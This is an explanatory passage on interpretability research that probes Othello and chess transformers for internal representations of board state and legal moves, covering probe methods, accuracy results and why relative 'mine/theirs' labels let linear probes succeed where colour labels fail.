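# Probing Othello and Chess Transformers for Representations of Legal Moves

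## The games, the models and how a probe works

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. It takes in a sequence of symbols and outputs a probability for every symbol that could come next. Most transformers are trained on text, but one can also be trained on lists of moves from a board game, without being given the board or the rules. After training on enough games, such a move-sequence model continues new games with moves that are nearly always legal. There is a small research literature on what happens inside the network when it does this.

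Researchers probe game-playing transformers because of a disagreement about language models. Some hold that these models rely on surface statistics, a long list of correlations between symbols, and others that training on sequences produces an internal model of the process that generated them. Board games are useful for testing this because the exact state of the board is known, while nobody can write down the exact state of the world behind a paragraph of ordinary text. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) proposed chess as a test case for this reason in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) then chose Othello in *Emergent World Representations*, because it has simpler rules but still far too many possible games for a network to memorise. Many later studies examine their network, Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues studied it with probes,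 which are small classifiers that take the network's internal activations as input and predict the state of the board.

### Othello

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other, so it can change colour, but it never moves to another square. Four discs fill the centre at the start, Black moves first, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. (Winning plays almost no part in what follows.)

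Nearly all the difficulty in determining whether an Othello move is legal comes from one condition, which the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* calls "outflanking" and the research literature mostly shortens to "flanking". A disc placed on an empty square flanks in one of the eight horizontal, vertical or diagonal directions if an unbroken run of one or more opposing discs starts on the next square and is followed immediately by a disc of the player's own colour. A move is legal if it flanks in at least one direction. The player then flips every disc in every flanked run to their own colour.

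A run stops at the first disc of the player's own colour, so a move cannot flip discs beyond it. Only discs in a direct line with the one just placed can flip, so flips do not cause further flips. A player who cannot flank any discs forfeits the turn, a player who can must move, and the game ends when neither player can move. The board starts with 60 empty squares, so a game lasts at most 60 moves. After a forfeit the same colour moves twice in a row, but the move lists do not mark this, so counting the moves does not always show whose turn it is.

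*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) divides the rules for a legal Othello move into three conditions: the square must be empty, the disc must flank at least one of the opponent's discs, and it must be that player's turn. A move can be illegal by failing any of the three.

### One opening, worked through

Li and colleagues name squares with letters for rows and numbers for columns, so C4 is directly below B4. (Chess notation and the federation's rules use letters for columns and numbers for rows.) In their set-up, Black starts on D4 and E5, and White on D5 and E4. Black's four possible first moves are C5, D6, E3 and F4.

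Say Black plays C5. Directly below it come White's disc on D5 and then Black's own disc on E5, so the move flanks D5, and that disc flips. White now has a single disc left, on E4, and every White move has to use it as the far end of a run. Only C4, C6 and E6 qualify. C4 flanks D4, E6 flanks E5, and C6 flanks D5 along the diagonal. The middle of the board looks like this, with White to move:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
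|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | | *legal* | Black | *legal* |
| **D** | | Black | Black | |
| **E** | | White | Black | *legal* |
| **F** | | | | |

Touching an opposing disc is not enough to make a move legal. D6 touches black discs on C5, D5 and E5, but White cannot play there because none of the lines through them ends at a white disc.

The example contains three things that are easy to confuse. The move history is the list of moves so far, here just C5. The board state is what is on each square, here black discs on C5, D4, D5 and E5, a white disc on E4, and nothing elsewhere. The legal set is all the moves the rules allow next, here C4, C6 and E6.

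The history determines the board state, and the board state together with the player to move determines the legal set. Different histories can produce the same board, as C5 E6 F3 E3 F4 and C5 E6 F4 E3 F3 do. Different boards can also share a legal set. White has the same three replies whether Black opens with C5 or D6. If it were Black's turn again after C5, the legal set would be E3, F3 and F4, none of which is legal for White. In the scheme of Cao and colleagues, a White move to C5 on that board would break the empty-square condition, a move to D6 the flanking condition, and a move to E3 the turn condition.

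### Chess

Whether a chess move is legal depends on different kinds of rules, rather than a single condition like flanking. The move must meet every relevant article in a fairly long list set by the international chess federation (FIDE, 2022).

First, each type of piece moves differently. Bishops move along diagonals, rooks along ranks and files (the board's rows and columns), and queens along all of these, but none of the three can pass over another piece. Knights jump two squares along a rank or file and one square to the side. Pawns can advance one square, or two on their first move, and they capture diagonally forward. Kings move one square in any direction. No piece can land on a square occupied by its own side. Toshniwal and colleagues give the example of the position after six opening moves (e4 e5, Nf3 Nc6, d4 h6), in which White's bishop on f1 can move to exactly five squares: e2,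 d3, c4, b5 and a6. Predicting g1 would be wrong because bishops don't move along ranks, and predicting g2 would be wrong because White's own pawn is there.

A move also may not leave or put the player's own king in check (under attack). This rule can forbid moves that a piece's own movement rule allows. For example, a knight that stands between its king and an enemy rook on an otherwise clear file cannot move at all, because any move would expose the king. Such a piece is called pinned. Detecting a pin requires considering at least three pieces together, and none of them need have moved recently.

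Whether castling and en passant captures are legal depends on earlier moves. In castling, the king moves two squares towards a rook, and the rook moves to the square the king crossed. Neither piece may have moved before, the squares between them must be empty, and the king may not start on, cross or land on an attacked square. In en passant, if a pawn advances two squares and lands beside an enemy pawn, the enemy pawn may capture it as though it had advanced only one square, but only on the next move.

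In chess, unlike in Othello, the pieces on the board and the player to move do not fully determine which moves are legal. Two boards with the same arrangement of pieces can differ in whether White may still castle, so FIDE treats positions as the same only if the possible moves match as well as the pieces. Even a probe that correctly identified the piece on every square would not always be enough to tell which moves are legal.

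### From a list of moves to a prediction

A transformer processes input that its designers have divided into units called tokens. In Othello-GPT, each token is a move, and the vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The network converts each token into a vector of 512 numbers, called its embedding, which starts random and changes during training. The input doesn't indicate that C4 is next to B4, or that the tokens correspond to squares on a grid.

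Eight layers then process the vectors. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the sequence, and only forwards, so that the vector at the tenth move can draw on the first nine moves but not on the eleventh. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what came before; each adds its output to a running total:

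x(next layer) = x + attention output + MLP output

This running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the previous layers. The paper compares it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself, but carries everything that one layer passes to another. It is therefore the natural place to look for a representation of the board. After each layer, it contains one vector of 512 numbers for each move in the game.

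After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector into 60 scores, called logits. A function called softmax converts these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. Training shows the network a game and slightly adjusts all of its roughly 25 million weights to raise the probability it gives to each next move. The penalty for each move is −log p, where p is that probability.

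Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million synthetic games of legal but otherwise random moves. They trained another version on 80% of a set of about 140,000 championship games, keeping the rest for validation. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) describes every legal move in the synthetic games as equally likely. If so, the best prediction gives equal probability to every legal move and none to illegal moves, although the training data doesn't label moves as legal or illegal. After C5, for example, the best prediction is one third each on C4, C6 and E6, which gives the lowest possible average penalty of log 3, or about 1.10. Any probability placed on an illegal square increases that penalty.

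In games between people, by contrast, the best prediction follows the players' preferences, so a legal but pointless move should get almost no probability. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a pair of models called Chess-GPT on 16 million human games from Lichess. One has 8 layers and 25 million weights, and the other has 16 layers and 50 million. Each token is one of 32 characters, so a knight move written Nf3 takes three predictions. Toshniwal and colleagues instead split each move into the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. Given a game followed by "f1", their model predicts a destination for the piece on f1, which anyone can check against the rules without a probe.

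### What a probe does

Take the residual stream vector x after some layer, at the position of the latest move. For each square of the board, a linear probe computes

softmax(Wx)

where W is a table of weights that turns the 512 numbers into three scores, one for each thing that could be on an Othello square. Over 64 squares that comes to 98,304 weights. Each score is a weighted sum, so the probe can pick up a property only if the property lies along some direction in the space of activations. It cannot detect, say, that exactly one of two features is present. A nonlinear probe can, because it has a hidden layer in between:

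softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

Here W₂ produces a set of intermediate numbers, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₁ combines the results. A nonlinear probe can find information in more forms than a linear one, but a high score is weaker evidence that the model represents that information, because the probe may have computed some of it itself.

Training a probe requires labels, which a program can generate automatically for board games. The researchers run recorded games through the trained network, save the activations, and replay the same moves in an ordinary game program to label the contents of each square. They then adjust the probe's weights, but not the network's, until the probe's predictions match the labels as closely as possible. They train a separate probe for each layer and compare the results to see where the information becomes available.

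A probe should be judged by its score on games it did not train on. Nanda and colleagues tested their probe on 1,000 held-out games. Karvonen trained probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000. These probes choose among 13 possibilities for each square (empty, or one of six piece types in two colours). Li and colleagues were less strict. They split individual pairs of activation and square label 80 to 20, rather than splitting whole games, so positions from the same game could appear in both the training and test sets.

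Probes can be trained to predict things other than the state of the board. Cao and colleagues also trained probes to classify moves as legal or illegal. In both cases, a high score shows that the information can be extracted from the network's activations, but not whether the network uses it. To test that, researchers edit the activations while the network is running and check whether its predictions change to match the edit.

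### Other instruments, and two scores

The logit lens applies the network's own output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which gives the moves that would score highest if the network stopped there. It requires no labels or training. Nanda and colleagues used it at each layer to find where the legal moves first rank highest.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network, trained without labels to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a small subset of a much larger collection of directions. Cao and colleagues compared autoencoders with 8,192 directions for a 512-number vector, of which roughly 180 to 260 are active at a time. Researchers hope that single directions will match single facts, such as a disc of a given colour on a given square, and they check for such matches after training.

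Accuracy can be misleading when one answer is rare. Black's opening move C5 flips one disc, so a probe for flipped squares that always answered "not flipped" would be right on 63 of 64 squares without ever finding a flipped one. Its F1 score would be zero. F1 combines precision P (the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct) and recall R (the share of actual positives that it finds) as 2PR/(P + R). AUROC applies when a method gives each case a number instead of a yes or no. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, such as an illegal move, gets a higher number than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

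### A set of actions that anyone can list

In Othello and chess, the legal moves are few, and a short program can list them exactly for any position, including positions no one has ever played. A claim that a network encodes the legal moves can therefore be checked square by square. Such claims are hard to test in most settings because nobody can list everything a system could do next.

The move history determines which moves are legal, so any activations that preserve the history contain the answer in some form. A strong enough probe could compute the legal moves from those activations even if the network had not, so its success would not show how much of that computation the network had done. The activations might represent the legal moves directly, the board position from which those moves follow, or cruder cues that usually identify the same squares.

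## What the models' move predictions show about legality

The moves a model predicts are the most direct evidence about legality. Toshniwal and colleagues could test these predictions one piece at a time because their chess notation puts the starting square first. They write a bishop's move from f1 to b5 as f1b5, so a prompt that ends in f1 identifies the piece to be moved. In standard notation, the move is Bb5, and a prompt that stops after the B could mean either of White's bishops.

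A 12-layer transformer trained on 200,000 chess games was tested on 1,000 positions, each 51 to 100 moves into a game it had not trained on. When the prompt gave the starting square of the piece that really moved next, the model's top-ranked destination was legal 97.7% of the time. A random guess among the 64 squares would be legal about 8% of the time, since the pieces had roughly five legal destinations each. Accuracy was lower with less training data, at 92.9% for 50,000 games and 74.0% for 15,000. The model trained on 200,000 games dropped to 91.9% when the prompt gave the square of a different piece that could legally move.

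Toshniwal and colleagues also tested whether a model could locate a piece. In training, they inserted the moving piece's letter before a random 15% of moves, so that the model would predict a knight's square after a prompt ending in N. The top-ranked square held a movable piece of the right type at least 99.6% of the time, which comes close to reading the board from the model's predictions alone.

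### How often the top choice is legal

The chess prompts make it easier to predict a legal move because they name a piece that can legally move. Othello-GPT's prompts don't include part of the next move, since each token is a whole move. Li and colleagues checked whether Othello-GPT's top-ranked move was legal at every step of games held back from training. The table gives their error rates alongside those that Karvonen reports for Chess-GPT.

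| Model | Training games | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT, untrained | none | 93.29% |
| Othello-GPT | about 112,000 championship games | 5.17% |
| Othello-GPT | 20 million synthetic games | 0.01% |
| Othello-GPT | 20 million synthetic games, none opening with C5 | 0.02% |
| Chess-GPT, 8 layers | 16 million human games | 0.4% |
| Chess-GPT, 16 layers | 16 million human games | 0.2% |

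The row without C5 is a test for memorisation. Li and colleagues trained a network without any games that start with C5, one of Black's four opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The network still almost never chose an illegal move, although it had seen none of the test sequences. Li and colleagues conclude that memorised sequences cannot explain its performance.

They add the caveat that different move orders can lead to the same board. For example, C5 C6 D6 and D6 C6 C5 both end with black discs on C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5 and white discs on C6 and E4, but only the first sequence is missing from the reduced training set. The test therefore rules out that the network memorised a list of games, but not that it learned which moves follow from particular boards. This overlap should matter mainly in the opening, because two random games are very unlikely to share a board after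 a few dozen moves.

Karvonen checked for memorisation by searching the training data for the games that Chess-GPT played. In a sample of 100 games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn (20 moves in total).

### Three measures of legality

"The model predicts legal moves" can mean at least three things: that its top choice is legal, that its top N choices are exactly the N legal moves, or that nearly all of its probability falls on legal moves. These can disagree. Take the position after Black opens with C5, where White can legally play C4, C6 or E6 but not D6, and imagine two models with these predictions:

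| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 30% | 97% |
| C6 | 30% | 1.5% |
| E6 | 30% | 0.5% |
| D6 (illegal) | 1% | 1% |
| All other squares (illegal) | 9% | 0% |
| **Top choice legal?** | yes | yes |
| **Top three are the legal set?** | yes | no |
| **Probability on legal moves** | 90% | 99% |

Sampling from Model A's predictions would produce an illegal move 10% of the time, compared with 1% for Model B. However, Model A ranks every legal move above every illegal one, while Model B ranks an illegal move above a legal one. Both models would get a perfect score on a test that checks only whether the top-ranked move is legal.

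Of the three measures, the top-N measure comes closest to testing whether a model's predictions contain the legal set. Li and colleagues use it to score their edits of Othello-GPT's activations, counting each illegal move in the top N and each legal move missing from it. It is still lenient in one way, because the scorer supplies N. The model has to rank the legal moves above the illegal ones, but it doesn't have to indicate how many are legal.

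Toshniwal and colleagues report the same kind of score, called R-precision. For a piece with five legal destinations, it is the share of the model's top five choices that are legal. The model whose top choice was legal 97.7% of the time scored 85.6%. They attribute the gap to training on real games, in which players choose meaningful moves rather than any legal move.

### Games that Othello-GPT generates by itself

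Cao and colleagues used Othello-GPT to generate 1,000 games. They chose the first move evenly from the four legal openings and sampled the other 58 from the model's predicted probabilities. When a sampled move was illegal, they kept it and continued the game. Every move was legal in 885 of the games.

Illegal moves appeared in 11.5% of the games sampled from Othello-GPT, which is equivalent to an illegal move about 0.2% of the time, or roughly twenty times the 0.01% error rate for its top choices. At the top-choice error rate, only about 0.6% of games of this length would contain an illegal move. The two results are consistent because most of the illegal moves in the sampled games must have come from small probabilities on squares that were not the model's top choice, which a top-choice test doesn't measure.

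Cao and colleagues also calculated the probability of illegal moves directly from the model's predictions, and found that it reaches 7.1% at move 58. Their main text presents this as the chance that the next move is illegal. However, their appendix gives the formula as

1 − ∏(1 − p(t))

where p(t) is the probability on illegal moves at step t and the product runs over all the steps so far. This is the chance that a game has included at least one illegal move by that point, so it would climb during a game even if p(t) stayed constant. It comes out lower than 11.5% partly because the average at each step includes only games that are still legal.

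Karvonen sampled from Chess-GPT in a similar way, drawing five moves in each of 5,000 positions. The 8-layer model's moves were legal 99.8% of the time and the 16-layer model's 99.9%. Even at 99.9% per move, about 4% of 40-move stretches would contain at least one illegal move.

### A chess model that receives the board

A move-sequence model may predict an illegal move because it has tracked the pieces incorrectly or because it has applied the rules wrongly to the right position. A model that takes the board as input can make only the second mistake. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a model of this kind with 270 million weights on about 525 million positions, each labelled with the move a chess engine rated best.

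On 2,000 test positions of the kinds it had trained on, the transformer that was given the board always had a legal move as its top choice. It was also tested on kinds of positions kept out of training, such as boards with three white queens or a shuffled back row. For most of these kinds, its top choice was legal in at least 96% of positions, and in an extreme set with up to 15 white knights it was legal in 90.2%. In one set of 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles, it made only four illegal choices, all of them moves by pinned pieces. A transformer can evidently learn to apply the rules almost perfectly when it is given the board. Some of Chess-GPT's errors may therefore come from mistakes in tracking the pieces, although the two models differ too much in size and training to say how many.

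Mészáros and colleagues also tracked the total probability that the model assigned to legal moves during training. They describe its rise towards 1 as the model starting to identify all the legal moves. The total can't show that, because a model that put all its probability on a single legal move would also reach 1. Model B in the table above comes close to doing this.

### Why legality must be readable at the output

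For a model trained on random play, the training penalty itself settles part of the question. Suppose that k moves are legal in some position and that each is equally likely to come next. The expected penalty is then

L = −(1/k) Σ log pᵢ

where the sum runs over the k legal moves and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to move i. Let m be the total probability on legal moves. For any fixed m, the penalty is lowest when the model divides m equally among them, so that each gets m/k. It then comes to

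L = log k − log m

The penalty is lowest when m, the total probability on legal moves, is 1, so the best prediction gives each of the k legal moves exactly 1/k and illegal moves zero. Softmax can't produce an exact zero, so a real model can only approach this. Increasing m also lowers the penalty very little once m is close to 1. Raising m from 0.9 to 1 lowers the penalty by about 0.105, but raising it from 0.998 to 1 lowers it by only 0.002. This may be why Othello-GPT still makes an occasional illegal move when sampled.

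The model's probabilities come from its logits, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities:

ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ = log(pᵢ / pⱼ)

If ten legal moves get about 10% each and an illegal move gets 0.01%, the legal moves' logits are higher by log 1,000, or about 6.9. In a model that predicts well, then, the logits of legal moves are clearly above those of illegal ones. Each logit is also a weighted sum of the numbers in the final residual stream vector, after a standard rescaling step:

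ℓᵢ = wᵢ · x̂

Here x̂ is the rescaled vector and wᵢ is the set of weights for square i in the output matrix. A linear probe performs the same kind of calculation, so the output matrix is in effect a linear probe for legality that the model learned during training.

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the cut-off between legal and illegal moves could differ from one position to the next. Subtracting the average logit largely removes this problem, and the result is still a weighted sum of x̂. If all the legal moves shared one logit and all the illegal moves shared a lower one, the average would fall between them, so legal moves would score above zero and illegal moves below it, however many of each there were. Real logits vary within each group, but a probe trained on many positions can adjust its weights.

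Any network that predicts random legal play well must have a final activation from which a linear probe can read the set of legal moves, whether the network tracks the board or uses a collection of shortcuts. Finding the legal set there in a good Othello model therefore doesn't show how the model works. It is more informative to find out at which layer legality first becomes readable and what the network computes it from, since the training penalty determines neither. Cao and colleagues, for instance, probe for legality at a layer before the last.

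### Whether the synthetic games really were uniform

The derivation assumes that each legal move was equally likely, but Li and colleagues describe their data in two ways that don't quite match. They mention both "legal but otherwise random moves" and sampling uniformly from the leaves of the game tree, which are the complete games. Sampling this way would favour moves with more possible continuations, so a move that led to twice as many complete games as another would appear twice as often in the data.

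The games were probably generated by picking uniformly at random among the legal moves at each turn, which is how Nanda describes them in *Actually Othello GPT Has a Linear Emergent World*, a blog post that preceded the paper with Lee and Wattenberg. Sampling evenly from all complete games would also require counting the continuations of every move, which is impractical for a tree this large.

Cao and colleagues tested whether moves were spread evenly over the legal options in a public collection of about 990,000 synthetic games, which is not the set that Li and colleagues trained on. They grouped games with the same first five moves and examined the sixth. No group of 400 or more games deviated significantly from an even spread.

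Even if the games came from sampling leaves of the game tree, most of the argument would still hold. Every legal move that leads to a complete game would still have some probability, and every illegal move would have none. But the best prediction would no longer be 1/k for each legal move, and legal moves with few continuations would be harder to tell from illegal ones.

### Why skilled play blurs the line

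Training on skilled play weakens the argument. If players choose a particular legal move once in a million similar positions, the model should give it a probability of one in a million. That may be no higher than the probability it gives an illegal move, in which case the logits don't distinguish the two. Readers made this point in the discussion of *Large Language Models Learn to Represent the World*, a post on the LessWrong forum. One argued that no amount of watching top-level games could show that the rules don't forbid one particular bad move in one particular position.

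The 5.17% error rate of the championship version of Othello-GPT probably has more to do with the size of its training set than with skilled play. The model's top choice is usually a move that people often make, so it should be legal even if the model can't tell bad moves from illegal ones. The championship set was nearly 180 times smaller than the synthetic one. Chess-GPT learned from human games too, but from 16 million of them, and its error rate is far lower. The results of Toshniwal and colleagues with 15,000, 50,000 and 200,000 games also suggest that training set size matters.

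Positions that skilled players would not reach are a harder test. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) describes a model trained on real Othello games and tested on sequences of random legal moves. The model's next move was legal 95% of the time on average, but only 88% after 15 moves.

The argument about the output is even weaker for Chess-GPT, because its logits are for characters rather than moves. It predicts the N, the f and the 3 of Nf3 from three different activations, so no single activation has to separate all the legal moves from the illegal ones. If a probe on such a model could distinguish legal moves that nobody plays from illegal moves, it would have found information that the training loss does not directly require.

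## Reading the board from activations in Othello and chess models

The most obvious way for a network to find the legal moves is to work out what is on each square and then apply the rules. If Othello-GPT does this, its activations should contain the board state.

### Othello squares labelled by colour

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. They did not test the simpler distinction between occupied and empty squares, because it follows too directly from the input. A square outside the centre is occupied exactly when its token has already appeared. Colour is much harder to determine, because a disc placed on move 10 may have flipped several times by move 40, and each flip depended on a whole line of squares at the time.

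Linear probes did poorly on the network trained on synthetic games. Their lowest error rate was 20.4%, after the third layer. Nonlinear probes did far better. Their error rate fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, then rose to 4.6% after the eighth. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board is essentially nonlinear.

Li and colleagues also varied the size of the nonlinear probes' hidden layer and found that larger probes were more accurate. The information may have been present in a form that is hard to extract, or the larger probes may have done more of the computation themselves. Probes of moderate size were most accurate on squares that had last changed neither very recently nor long ago. They suggest that the network takes a while to encode a change and later begins to lose the information.

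Nonlinear probes did worse on the championship version of Othello-GPT, with an error rate of at least 9.4% at every layer, or about six wrong squares per board.

### Squares labelled by player

Nanda and colleagues probed the same synthetic-game network but labelled each square "mine", "yours" (also called "theirs") or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. With this relative encoding, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy on held-out games. Linear probes in the same paper reached only 75.0% with colour labels. Changing the labels made the linear probes more accurate than the nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues.

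The table gives the accuracy of three kinds of probe as a percentage of squares. The first two columns of scores are converted from error rates in Li and colleagues, and the last column comes from Nanda and colleagues.

| After layer | Linear, colour labels | Nonlinear, colour labels | Linear, relative labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1 | 88.7 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 79.5 | 92.5 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 79.6 | 95.2 | 97.2 |
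| 4 | 79.4 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 78.9 | 97.6 | 99.0 |
| 6 | 78.4 | 98.2 | 99.4 |
| 7 | 77.8 | 98.3 | 99.6 |
| 8 | 76.9 | 95.4 | 99.5 |

Li and colleagues number their results from 1 to 8, and Nanda and colleagues from 0 to 7, so the alignment of the last column is partly a guess. The table treats 0 as the output of the first layer. By the second paper's definition, 0 should mean the embedding, before any layer has run, but the embedding contains only the latest move and its place in the sequence, which can't be enough to classify 90.9% of the board. If the table's reading is wrong, the last column should move up by one layer, which would not affect the comparison much.

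Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same thing in an 8-layer Othello model they trained themselves. Linear probes with relative labels even worked on a single-layer model. This fits the 90.9% in the first row of the table and suggests that much of the board can be recovered without many layers of computation.

### Why colour defeats a linear probe

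In the same opening, after Black plays C5, it is White's turn, so White's disc on E4 is "mine" and Black's disc on C5 is "theirs". Suppose White replies with C4, which flips D4 from black to white. It is now Black's turn. E4 and C5 keep their colours, but E4 becomes "theirs" and C5 becomes "mine". D4 changes colour but remains "theirs". In general, a move switches the relative label of every disc already on the board except those it flips.

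To see what this does to a probe, let m be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let t be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = +1:

| | Mine (m = +1) | Theirs (m = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Black to move (t = +1)** | black | white |
| **White to move (t = −1)** | white | black |

This pattern is called an exclusive-or, and no weighted sum of m and t can reproduce it. Suppose that a score am + bt + c were positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases would require

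a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0

Adding these gives c > 0. The two white cases would require

a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0

Adding these gives c < 0, which is a contradiction. A linear probe therefore can't recover colour from a network that represents m and t along separate directions, however accurately it represents each.

A hidden layer solves the problem with two units, one computing ReLU(m + t) and the other ReLU(−m − t). Their sum is 2 for a black disc, because m and t are equal, and 0 for a white disc, because they cancel. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes could have reached their high accuracy by combining two linear features in this way.

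The exclusive-or also explains the size of the linear probes' error. If the four cases in the table are equally common, neither m nor t helps a linear probe predict colour, so it can only guess. Li and colleagues report that about 53% of squares are empty on average. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right on 53 + 47/2, or about 76.5%, of squares. The linear probes with colour labels peaked at 79.6% accuracy in one paper and 75.0% in the other.

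### What "not linearly represented" means

Both papers studied the same network and activations. Li and colleagues were right that colour is not linearly readable, and Nanda and colleagues say that their results do not contradict the earlier ones. A failed linear probe is evidence only about the labels it was trained on, so the failure to read colour linearly does not rule out a linear representation of the board.

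Nanda and colleagues call this danger "projecting our preconceptions" and give an example from physics. Suppose a network calculates the gravitational force between two objects, and one of its neurons contains the square of the distance between them. We could describe the neuron as a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The second description may be more natural, since Newton's formula uses the square.

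A researcher who tried enough labellings might also find one that worked by luck. In this case, there is an independent reason to expect relative labels. If every disc on an Othello board changed colour and the turn passed to the other player, the legal moves would stay the same. With relative labels, a network can use the same flanking pattern for both players (an empty square, then a run of "theirs", then "mine"), whereas with colour labels it would need separate versions for Black and White. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads (the separate units within a layer's attention part) that alternate between even and odd moves, so that each attends only to one player's moves.

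The labels used by Nanda and colleagues have a small flaw because they depend on whether the move number is odd or even. After a player forfeits a turn, the label "mine" goes to the wrong player's discs until another forfeit. A probe that correctly identified the player to move would score lower on those positions. This could contribute to the fall in accuracy they observed near the end of games, though they do not discuss it.

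*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the activations contain a second linear copy of the board. The researchers trained a probe for each square on activations from the end of layer 5, using 50,000 games, and the probes reached 99.4% accuracy. They then removed the directions each probe used (only two per square matter, because softmax depends on the differences between the three scores) and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes were 33% accurate, which the researchers describe as random, and they conclude that the representation is unique.

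The 33% figure would be chance level if the three labels were equally common, but always predicting "empty" should be right about half the time. A well-trained probe shouldn't do worse than that unless the score gives each label equal weight. The result still suggests that little linear information about a square remains after those two directions are removed, although the model could still encode the square's state nonlinearly.

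### Empty squares and flipped discs

Of the three relative labels, "empty" is easier to compute than the other two. A square is empty if nobody has played there, so the network only has to pass on which tokens have appeared. Nanda and colleagues found that attention does this in the first layer. They compared the vector that an attention head adds to later positions when a given move has been played with the probe's direction for "empty" on that square. The average cosine similarity over the 60 playable squares was −0.862, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions, so the "empty" direction is close to "not played".

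In the first layer, the probe also distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before attention and 98.9% immediately after it. The later layers must therefore mainly compute which player owns each disc.

Linear probes can also detect flips, which change who owns a disc. Nanda and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as flipped or not flipped by the latest move. The F1 score rose from 74.8% at the earliest layer they report to a peak of 97.1% two layers before the last.

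It is surprising that the network represents flips, because they are changes from one board to the next rather than part of the board state. Othello-GPT can't update a stored board after every move for a whole game, as an ordinary program would, because each update would need the result of the previous one from an earlier layer, and there are only eight layers for up to 60 moves. Nanda and colleagues regard the flipped-disc result as a hint about how the network computes the board, but they do not work out the method.

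### Structure shared between squares

A linear probe for the whole Othello board has 192 directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares. The probe doesn't relate the direction for "mine on C4" to the directions for "mine on C5" or "theirs on C4". *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) tests whether the directions have parts in common.

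They used an idea that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 for storing structured facts in vectors. Each square s has a vector rₛ, and each label c has a vector f_c. Multiplying the two gives a small matrix, rₛf_cᵀ, which represents the fact that square s has label c. Adding the matrices for all 64 squares represents the whole board:

B = Σ rₛ f_c(s)ᵀ

where c(s) is the label of square s. The probe works in the opposite direction. A learned linear map M turns the 512 numbers of an activation into a matrix B, and the score for label c on square s is

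score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

The probe learns the square vectors, the label vectors and M together. All squares must share the same three label vectors, and each square must use one vector for all three labels.

With square vectors of 52 numbers and label vectors of two, the probe reached 99% accuracy. It has 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probe. The label vectors need at least two dimensions. In the trained probe, one dimension separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates "mine" from "theirs". Lee and colleagues multiplied out the probe's parts to get a single direction for each square and label. These directions were very similar to those of linear probes they had trained separately.

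This similarity would be trivial if the square vectors had 64 numbers, because each square could have its own dimension and the new probe would be the linear probe in another form. The vectors have only 52 numbers, so the squares have to share dimensions. Lee and colleagues compared the result with a standard way of compressing the linear probe, which keeps only its most important directions. The linear probe's accuracy fell to 85% when it was compressed to roughly as many weights as the tensor product probe, and it needed about 50% more weights than the tensor product probe to get back to 99%.

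This comparison probably overstates the tensor product probe's advantage, because Lee and colleagues trained that probe within its limits from the start but compressed the linear probe after training. A linear probe trained to be small might have done better than 85%.

The square vectors give separate evidence of structure. For each square, the researchers looked up the squares with the most similar vectors, and about 60% of these were its neighbours on the board. In Othello-GPT, the number of rows and columns between squares also explained 54% of the variation in their similarity. This fell to 24% when the researchers replaced the network's activations with sums of random vectors that encoded the same boards, so the statistics of Othello positions explain some of the pattern but apparently not all. Li and colleagues had noticed something similar in 2022, when they plotted the weights of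 their probes and saw a rough grid.

Flanking depends on squares that lie in a line, so a representation in which nearby squares are related could help in finding legal moves. Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT works this way, and they leave the connection to the network's mechanisms for future work. They chose the form of the probe in advance, and several sets of vectors can produce identical scores.

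### Chess

The weak results for championship Othello raised the possibility that models learn a board that probes can read only when trained on huge sets of random games. Karvonen notes that Nanda and colleagues' techniques also worked poorly on the model trained on human games. He suspected the small dataset was the cause, and trained Chess-GPT on about 120 times as many human games.

He trained 64 linear probes, each with 13 possible labels, for positions before White's moves and another 64 for positions before Black's. This avoids the exclusive-or in a different way. When White is always the player to move, t is constant, so white pieces are always "mine" and black pieces "theirs". Colour and ownership then give the same labels, and a linear probe can learn them. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports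 that linear probes on chess models succeed with relative labels but not with colour labels, as in Othello.

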